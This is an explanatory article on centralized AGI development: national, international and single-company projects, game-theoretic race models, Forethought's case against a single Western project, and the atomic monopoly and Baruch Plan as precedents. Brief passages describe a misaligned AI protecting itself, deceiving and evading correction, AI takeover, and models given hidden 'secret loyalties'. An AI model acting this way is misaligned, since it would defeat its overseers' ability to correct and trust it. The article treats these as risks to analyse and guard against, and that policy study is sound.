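# National, International and Single-Company Forms of Centralized AGI Development

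## What centralized AGI development means and how to judge it

Under centralized AGI development, only one project, or a small fixed number of projects, is allowed or able to build the most capable AI. Researchers and at least one US congressional commission have proposed versions of it, ranging from an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to a jointly owned international laboratory. Supporters mostly argue that it would be safer, because developers who compete with each other have reason to cut corners. Critics answer that whoever ran the only such project would hold enormous power, and that few people could stop them.

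### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that humans can do, though definitions vary widely in how much they require. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also requires the system to do the work more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, leaves out cost and physical labour and requires only that AI can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists his remark among rival definitions.

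*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar lower, at the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To try to make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues took ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, weighted them equally, and adapted the tests psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores no longer describe the frontier. The definition is still useful because it explicitly describes human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

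A system could match an educated adult and still be unable to run a chip factory or a weapons laboratory, and its owner might gain little advantage. Arguments about dominance mostly assume a more capable system. A law or treaty that took effect "at AGI" would also start on different dates under different definitions. Forethought's draft treaty for an international project leaves the decision about whether AGI has been reached, if necessary, to a committee of experts.

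A frontier developer is an organization, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Regulators need a measurable threshold and have tended to use computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about plans to train any model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed the same year, also singles out the developers of the most advanced and resource-intensive models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

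Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training them is expensive, but anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief who copies the weights avoids paying for the training, and the owner cannot recall the copy. A monopoly on AGI would therefore last only until someone else obtained the weights or trained an equally capable model.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A developer may specify a goal that only approximates the real one, or a system may learn a goal that fits its training data but apply it wrongly in new situations. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. *Assessing the Empirical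 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published threat models, includes a scenario in which misalignment leads to loss of control. A misaligned system may come to protect itself because staying in operation helps with almost any aim, and skill in deception, programming and long-term planning would help it evade correction.

### Why some people want fewer developers

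The safety argument for centralization is that a developer with no close rival could take the time to investigate problems. Suppose instead that two companies are three months apart, and the leader finds signs of deception in its newest model that would take four months to investigate. If the leader stops, the rival passes it, perhaps without having looked for the same problem. Both companies can foresee this, so both have a reason to look less hard for problems. Bengio and colleagues call the general pattern a "race to the bottom", in which competition drives actors to progressively reduce safety precautions to gain an advantage.

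How much centralization improves safety depends on how hard misalignment is to prevent, which nobody knows. In a passage that Hastings-Woodhouse quotes, Anthropic places the difficulty anywhere "from very easy to impossible". If it is easy, competing companies may prevent misalignment anyway, and centralization adds little. If it is impossible in the time available, a single project that continues anyway is no safer than competing ones. The argument for centralization is strongest in between, where some extra months of work would be enough to prevent misalignment.

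Some supporters of a single project want it for speed rather than caution. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI. Such a project would pool money and computing power to go faster. A centralized project could serve either purpose, so centralization alone is a poor guide to how a project will behave. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

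### Five forms

Centralization could take five main forms, which differ in who would own, run and oversee the work.

- A US government project: the federal government would own the models, its employees and contractors would run the work under the executive branch, and Congress would oversee it, perhaps through a board with legal powers of its own.
- Private companies under growing government control, or "soft nationalization": shareholders would still own the companies and managers would still run them, while officials oversaw and increasingly steered them through contracts, orders, security rules or shareholdings.
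- A multinational consortium: several governments would own the project under a treaty, an international staff or a hired company would run it, and a board of the member states would oversee it. The usual models are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global satellite communications network.
- One private company with a decisive lead: its shareholders would own it, its executives would run it, and its board and the government of its home country would oversee it.
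- Licensing that limits the number of developers: each licensed company would keep its own owners and managers, and a public regulator would decide who may train frontier models and would inspect those who do.

These forms overlap. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct the supply of materials. A president might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model, without nationalizing any firm, though lawyers dispute whether this would work. A consortium might likewise hire a private company to build its system. The forms also differ in what limits competition. A state can forbid rivals, while a company with a large lead is only ahead of them, and licensed companies still compete with each other.

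Most of these arrangements would centralize development only within one country or bloc. A US project or a consortium of democracies would leave China as an excluded power, meaning a major state that has no share in control of the project and strong reasons to build its own.

As of December 2026, no centralized AGI project exists. Several US companies compete closely at the frontier, with Chinese developers behind them. The US government's main agreement with the industry is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that leaves the six signatory companies separate (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). As late as 30 October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) urged the government to take them over.

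### What raises the stakes

An ordinary monopoly leads to high prices and slow improvement. People fear worse consequences from an AGI monopoly because of two linked ideas, the intelligence explosion and decisive strategic advantage.

An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Human researchers are scarce and slow to train. Once AI systems can do their work, a developer can run as many of them as its computers allow. The better methods they find make the next systems more capable or cheaper to run, and those systems find further improvements. Forethought illustrates the scale that believers have in mind with a gain of five orders of magnitude in algorithmic efficiency within a year, which means getting 100,000 times as much out of the same chips.

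If efficiency rose 100,000-fold in a year at a steady rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.6 each month. A developer three months behind the leader would then be using methods about 18 times less efficient, and one six months behind would be using methods about 300 times less efficient. If efficiency grew only threefold in a year, the methods of a developer six months behind would be about 1.7 times less efficient. The advantage from a six-month lead therefore depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves.

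A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The fear is that a project will automate its research, pull away from its rivals, and put its AI to military and economic use before they can catch up. The AI would not have to be a weapon, because general systems could help with planning, logistics, drones and cyber operations, as Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He adds that a large enough gap in economic growth would probably become a gap in military power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project becomes a de facto world government, though nobody set out to create one.

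Each link in this chain could fail. The same note lists a possible uneventful outcome, in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration among the plausible paths to 2030. But designers of a central project have to allow for the explosive case, because the project's benefits and dangers are greatest there. The two are linked, since a lead long enough for a project to stop and check its work may also be long enough for it to dominate. Forcing the leader to share its technology would reduce that danger but also shorten the time available for stopping.

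### The two questions

Two questions apply to every form. How much safety does it plausibly buy, and how much control does it put in how few hands?

To be safe, a project must first be able to pause, which takes time and authority. A lead over competitors provides the time, and Forethought considers even a few months' pause during an intelligence explosion potentially very valuable. The authority has to come from rules. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project decide in advance which risks would halt development, let technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency stop, and require a positive argument for safety before each new stage. Without such rules, a project with a year's lead might continue without pausing, especially if its backers had sold it to voters as the way to beat China.

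Merging companies ends the race between them, but other countries may speed up in response, and teams inside the merged project can still race each other. Judging whether centralization reduces racing therefore means estimating how much pressure to race remains after everyone has reacted.

The project must also protect its weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that without government help it may be impossible to keep well-resourced states from stealing weights. A rival that steals the weights can run the same model, so the project immediately loses its lead. State involvement is therefore an advantage, though a government could also guard several private companies.

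Competence is harder to judge from an organization chart. Bostrom compares managing fast AI progress to a military campaign, which commanders cannot run by regulation, and concludes that much would depend on the values and ability of the people in charge. Forethought worries that an international project's bureaucracy could make it fall behind or, worse, mishandle the technology badly enough for AI to take over. Any design can be judged partly by how quickly bad news from the engineers would reach someone with the power to act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants reports at regular intervals, at each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.

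It makes sense to assess control by first asking who can give orders. Ownership is a poor guide to this, because a privately owned company can still take instructions from an official. Bostrom observes that the US government usually owns no part of its large defence contractors but directs much of what they do, because it is their main customer, controls security clearances and exports, and places its own staff in their plants.

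Another criterion is who can refuse to cooperate with the project. Employees can resign or leak, shareholders can vote, suppliers can withhold chips, and courts can block an order. AGI could weaken employees' power to refuse, since a project whose AI does the work needs fewer willing people. Designers can also make refusal possible by technical means. Forethought proposes that, if technically feasible, a consortium encrypt the model's weights and divide them among its founding members so that no government could run the model alone.

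Outsiders can check an AGI project only if they have expertise, access and a motive to speak up. Rival developers have the expertise and the motive. Forethought argues that with only one project, fewer outsiders could spot malpractice, and it would probably be easier to give an AI "secret loyalties" (a hidden disposition to serve one person or faction). Auditors and legislators could still inspect the project, but only the parts it let them see.

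The last question is whether anyone could undo the arrangement after it had succeeded. Checks inside a monopoly are a matter of policy, and Forethought's researchers ask what would stop a central project from ignoring them once it had huge power. International ownership is no guarantee. In the worst case that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers, a "CERN for AI" makes it more likely that an oppressive or illegitimate government ends up with a monopoly on the technology. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim agreement whose members must settle permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, though, the strongest member might have little need for the others' consent.

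## Whether one project is safer than several

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to the bottom, in which several teams each want to build the first powerful AI. It calculates how many precautions each team would take. Economists still build on the paper, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

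### How a lead pays for safety

Each team in the model has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Only that team's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

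Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, since that is the probability that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore overtake if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can foresee this, so the most safety it can afford is

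s = Δ/e,

or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The second team then has nothing to gain by overtaking. It would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, so winning would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%, and at a lead of 0.5 the risk disappears. The leader wins in all these cases, and the risk comes from the safety it gives up to avoid being overtaken.

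When capabilities are public, the number of teams affects safety only by changing the gap between the best two. For example, three teams might have capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 0.8, their lead over the remaining team is 0.5 and they can choose complete safety. If the bottom two merge instead, the leader is no safer, and it is less safe if the merged team's capability exceeds 0.6.

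### More teams and more information

To compare different numbers of teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and average the risk over all possible draws. A high µ means that capability decides the race and that skimping on precautions gains little. They also vary what the teams know. With µ at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

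| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row of the table. With public information, this is because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth of µ with five. However, more teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team seldom beats many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

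Development is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing technology.

The case for a single project is weaker than these numbers make it look, because the model's assumptions largely guarantee that a lone team is safe. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, which by definition rules out disaster. A real monopolist might not know which precautions work, might hurry for money or an election, or might run its laboratory badly. The teams' payoffs also leave out what the winner does with a working AI, so the model cannot capture the harm a monopolist could do by using a safe system for its own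 ends.

### How much risk a monopolist would still take

Several economists have since modeled a monopolist that chooses its own level of risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two companies that scale up a technology until they decide to stop. Each step brings more profit and some chance of a disaster that permanently ends everyone's profits. A monopolist stops when the extra profit no longer justifies the extra danger, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that two rivals always go at least as far. A monopoly therefore gives the lowest risk that the companies in this model would choose, but that risk may be well above zero.

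*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the difference with a numerical model of the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but all the labs share the risk of catastrophe, so each one takes into account only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

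In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. If a common rule set one pace for three labs to maximize their joint payoff, the period would lengthen from 18 months to 69 and the risk would fall to 6%. With only one lab, Gan's condition for how far a lab slows down is the same as the condition for the common rule, so a monopolist would also run a risk of about 6%.

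The numbers are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until three labs chose to spend half their computing power on capability research. If the risk with three racing labs starts at 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The results also depend on safety research making steady progress during a delay. If it made none, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor a monopolist would slow down.

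The length of the possible delay matters almost as much. If the common rule could delay AGI's arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%. A national project with a foreign rival a year behind would be in roughly that position.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms mean more danger, because each one moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

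Extra money and computing power for each firm make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous when there are more. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Dziuda also suggests adding a cautious public project, which could reduce risk, even though it is one more developer, by making the private firms more careful.

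### Whether rivals can slow down without merging

If two companies could slow down, with or without an agreement, much of the safety argument for merging them would disappear. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when this could happen. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment and can see each other's progress. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm moves beyond a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate as safety research and institutions improve. If the danger beyond the threshold is small, both firms race. If it is large, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm in the lead will eventually pause until either safety or its rival catches up. If it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome can depend on what each firm expects of the other.

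Restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress. A firm that can keep its newest models secret until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking the truce. *Racing to Ruin* shows that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Information makes things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to lower it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can respond to restraint with restraint. Frontier developers are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms because they release models repeatedly and react to each other's releases, although outsiders see little of what they hold back.

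Other models differ on how far fear alone would restrain competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is, because waiting does not protect a player from the other's mistakes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two countries choose between a moratorium and a race with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to choose the moratorium. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can make firms deploy too early, but that competition may also lead them to delay so they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

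There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They took their opponent's previous choice into account, as mutual restraint requires, but those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Companies may not behave like participants in a laboratory game, but the result suggests that restraint would be hardest to maintain when one developer is behind.

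One company's restraint reduces risk less than a rule that applies to every company. In Gan's three-lab case, if one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut capability research only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm would slow the rest.

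Gan also finds that safety requirements lose some of their effect without a speed limit. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, lowers the risk only to 54%, because the labs respond by spending more on capability research too. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no speed limit, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. In Gan's model, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace only under a binding common rule or if every lab published its capability findings at once. Publishing everything would prevent any lab from gaining a lead, but foreign rivals could read the findings too.

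### One Western project or several

Most of these models leave out theft and the abuse of power, and treat competitors as interchangeable. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider all three issues in Forethought's assessment of a single Western project, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They define centralizing as merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one does pre-training, the large first stage of training a model. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as "American".

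They expect a single project to reduce racing inside the West, but perhaps not by much. Regulation might limit racing among several companies, and competition can also reward safety. Rivals have reason to scrutinize each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The net effect of competition inside the West therefore depends on whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to neglect safety, and nobody has measured either.

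The effect on racing with China is even less clear. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the US lead, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project, and China might respond by speeding up.

In the race model, whether a merger reduces risk depends on how rivals respond. Suppose the weakest of the three earlier teams, with capabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, is a foreign project with an enmity of 1. Before a merger, the risk is 60%, because of the domestic rival. After the top two merge, they lead the foreign project by 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If the merger provokes the foreign project into raising its capability to 0.6, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. In the discussion below Forethought's post, one of the two researchers draws the related conclusion that the case for merging the US and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the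 case for merging the American ones, because Washington can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft of model weights. But it would be a more tempting target, and thieves might start earlier, before its defences were ready. It might also have more employees who could leak the weights, since three companies with 100 employees each could become one project with 1,000.

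A commenter on the post argued the opposing case with a numerical example. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into a central project, and splitting the effort among three companies lowers the chance to 33% for each. The chance that at least one break-in succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. This assumes that the three attempts are independent and that any one theft is as damaging as stealing the central project's weights. One of the researchers replied that the US government could probably give strong protection to between two and five projects. They think centralizing would do more to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

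Forethought prefers several projects to one, and its deciding reason is the risk of concentrated power. Besides the loss of rivals who could expose malpractice, Hadshar and Davidson point to two other mechanisms. Competing companies have to sell their best models, which spreads AI's benefits and the power that comes with them, whereas a monopolist could keep its best systems to itself. Having fewer projects also allows each to have closer ties to the government, since there is only one president. Rules could reduce both effects, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or by barring the project from political lobbying. Competition is a more reliable protection than rules, since a company that stops selling loses its customers to a rival. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that competition can also increase the risk, because fierce competition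 gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal secret loyalties in a model.

They conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad" because they judge the gains in safety too small to make up for this. They call the work a rough research note and warn readers against confidence in either direction. Several of their reasons could turn out to be wrong. It may be impossible to secure more than one project well enough, regulation may fail to restrain Western companies, or China may lack the computing power to respond. Someone may design a single project with effective checks. The politically feasible form of a single project may be good, or the feasible form of several projects may be bad. Centralization may also prove unavoidable.

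The remaining possibility on their list is that AI takeover, or the spread of technologies that could end the world, is so much more likely than they believe that it outweighs the risks from concentrated power. This one probably matters most. They put the probability of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, so no arrangement could reduce it by more than that. Someone who starts from Gan's 75% could accept a great deal of concentrated power for even a modest chance of a large reduction. They also thought it fairly feasible to regulate the harmful effects of racing between Western companies, but the voluntary accord reached almost two years later weakens that argument because it leaves the companies free to go as fast as they like.

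Hadshar and Davidson are more confident in rejecting the claim that centralization is inevitable. Some people expect training to become so expensive that the market can support only one developer, but if revenues are more than twice the costs, a second project can split the market and still make money. Antitrust law also works against monopoly. Others expect that the first project to automate AI research will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Hadshar and Davidson would have the government prevent this through outside oversight, and by requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. A third argument is that the state will take over for reasons of national security, but they reply that it could use contracts and partnerships instead. These replies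 show that centralization is avoidable, though the government would have to act early and firmly to keep the leader from gaining a decisive advantage.

### Each project as another chance of disaster

The strongest objection in the discussion below the post applies even without racing. A commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, even if every project is equally careful. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance that at least one did would be 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

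The conclusion that fewer projects are better also depends on a premise the commenter stated explicitly, that one misaligned system does more harm than an aligned system can prevent. The commenter argued that attack is easier than defence because people are fragile, can be blackmailed, and seem to be endangered more than protected by technologies such as engineered pandemics. On this view, an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would not help much.

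Hadshar and Davidson replied that each project is also another attempt at alignment. One responsible company could find a solution and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous systems, or prove that safe development can be profitable, which would leave its rivals no excuse. They would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. Which is better depends on whether aligned systems can defend against misaligned ones. If a single misaligned system is enough for catastrophe, having five projects makes catastrophe certain, while the single project still has a 40% chance of being safe. If two aligned systems can expose or contain the other three, the world with five projects survives, while the single project has a 60% chance of failing with no other project to correct it.

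The commenter doubted that companies would give away a valuable solution and noted that few people could verify one. The draws also may not be independent. If developers use similar training methods, they would tend to fail together, and extra projects would add less risk than in the urn model but also fewer real alternatives. Gan tried both assumptions, with a main version that spreads a fixed danger across however many labs there are and another that gives each lab its own. Overall risk rose with the number of labs in both versions.

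One of the researchers thought the good example would outweigh the bad draw for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons of mass destruction. In a later exchange, the same researcher was more worried about racing but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and two probably better than six. Gan's numbers give that ranking some support, with a risk of catastrophe of 75% for three racing labs, 53% for two, and 47% for a single project that can delay by no more than a year. Going from three projects to two would remove 22 percentage points of risk, while going from two to one would remove only six more and eliminate the last competitor.

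## The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1949: a national monopoly and a failed international one

The US monopoly on atomic weapons, from July 1945 to August 1949, is the closest historical parallel to one project alone possessing a powerful new technology. Advocates of a national AGI project often cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, while advocates of an international project look to the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under a world authority.

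### How the Manhattan Project worked

President Roosevelt authorized the project at the end of 1941, partly out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. The US Army took it over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge that September. Groves answered to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, while a small committee led by Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science administrator, oversaw policy. Under Groves, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and companies such as DuPont built and ran government-owned factories.

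When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, he put the cost at two billion dollars and peak employment at 125,000 people, few of whom knew what they were making. Most members of Congress had approved the money without knowing its purpose. Truman learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945.

Secrecy left few people in a position to object. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), this mainly made Roosevelt think that Bohr might be a security risk. Germany, whose own bomb programme never got far, surrendered in May 1945. By then some of the project's scientists were warning the government about a postwar arms race, but the United States was still fighting Japan, and the project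 tested a bomb in July and supplied two more for use in August. The project did not slow down after its original rival was defeated, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects a central AGI project to use its lead to be more cautious.

Secrecy also misled the American government itself. In January 1946 its military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were.

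The Soviet Union learned a good deal about the project. Klaus Fuchs, a scientist in the British team, passed it information from inside. Groves himself supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb worked, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The first edition mentioned an unforeseen problem that had disrupted the reactors at Hanford. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, and Soviet readers found it by comparing the two. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) judged that the report revealed too little to help a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe, who could draw on later histories of the Soviet programme, call it especially helpful.

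### The 1946 Act and the break with Britain

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August, turned a wartime arrangement into a peacetime government monopoly. It transferred atomic work from the army to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country (the uranium-235 and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. The government compensated private owners, contractors could run the plants under frequent inspection, and anyone trading in uranium ore needed a licence. The monopoly lasted until 1954, when Congress opened atomic energy to licensed private firms.

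Congress created a joint committee of its own members to oversee the Commission, and the armed forces received a liaison committee that could appeal the Commission's decisions to the president. These checks applied to making bombs. The Act set no formal rules for using them, although in practice the military needed the president's authority (Wellerstein 2018, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*).

Britain lost the most from the Act's rules on information. It had started the first serious bomb programme, then paused it and joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, sending its experts to work there. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, signed a secret agreement on wartime cooperation in 1943 and a second document a year later that promised full collaboration after the war. They told so few people that Truman did not know of the understanding when he took office.

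In November 1945 Truman agreed in principle to "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. When, in April 1946, the British pressed for help building production plants, he replied that the phrase covered only basic science. According to Wu, American officials reasoned that the arrangement could not stay secret under the United Nations Charter, and public talks on international control were about to begin. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made the help illegal by forbidding the exchange of information with any foreign country on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

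Britain had already restarted its own programme after Hiroshima, so the Act was not the only cause of the bomb Britain tested in October 1952. But the Act left Britain no way to share in the American bomb. Britain had given up an independent programme in return for promises that one president made privately and the next could reinterpret, so it could not enforce them once the United States had the technology.

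### A world authority for atomic energy

American officials began designing an international monopoly before the Act passed. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission (a separate body from the American one) to propose ways to control the technology. Dean Acheson of the State Department led a committee to prepare the US position, which relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. Oppenheimer was the board's leading physicist. The board's plan, published in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

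The consultants began from the fact that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve the same steps for much of the way. If countries ran these steps and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to follow the material from mine to reactor and judge each operator's intentions. That would take a large force of experts who kept up with a fast-moving science, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers as police. Countries would also suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

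The report proposed to simplify inspection by removing the dangerous work from national control. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that produced fissionable material, and carry out research on explosives. Any country found operating its own plant of this kind would be breaking the rules, whatever it intended. The Authority would also spread its facilities among countries, so that no single country could seize them all if the system collapsed.

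Countries could still run "safe" activities under licence, including research reactors and power stations. For this, the consultants relied on denaturing, which meant mixing the fuel with another form of the same element so that it would be hard to use in a bomb. Critics attacked the idea within weeks, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped. The report also assumed that uranium deposits would be few enough to manage, but prospectors later found uranium in unexpected places.

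The consultants at first said little about how the United States would hand over its bombs. Acheson's committee insisted on a transition in stages. Bush argued that the US army was shrinking fast while Soviet forces remained large, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. The consultants thought a schedule would signal distrust, but added one because they expected someone else to write one if they refused. The final report put the handover of the bombs last and did not say when the United States would stop making them.

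### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining to private companies, subject to the Authority's control, and added punishment for violators. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic cases.

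Baruch justified this by warning in his speech that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a very different proposal.

| | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Soviet proposal, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
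| Existing bombs | The US stops production and disposes of its bombs once the control system is working | All countries give up production and destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| Inspection | The Authority's staff have free access to every member country | A committee recommends ways of checking compliance |
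| Punishment | Swift international penalties that no country can veto | Each country passes laws against violations, and the veto remains |

Under each side's proposal, the other side would have taken the first serious risk. Baruch's plan called for an early survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining assets, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and would have to reveal both at once. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process after the survey, having given up little. Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed the only atomic power before anyone had agreed how to detect a secret Soviet bomb.

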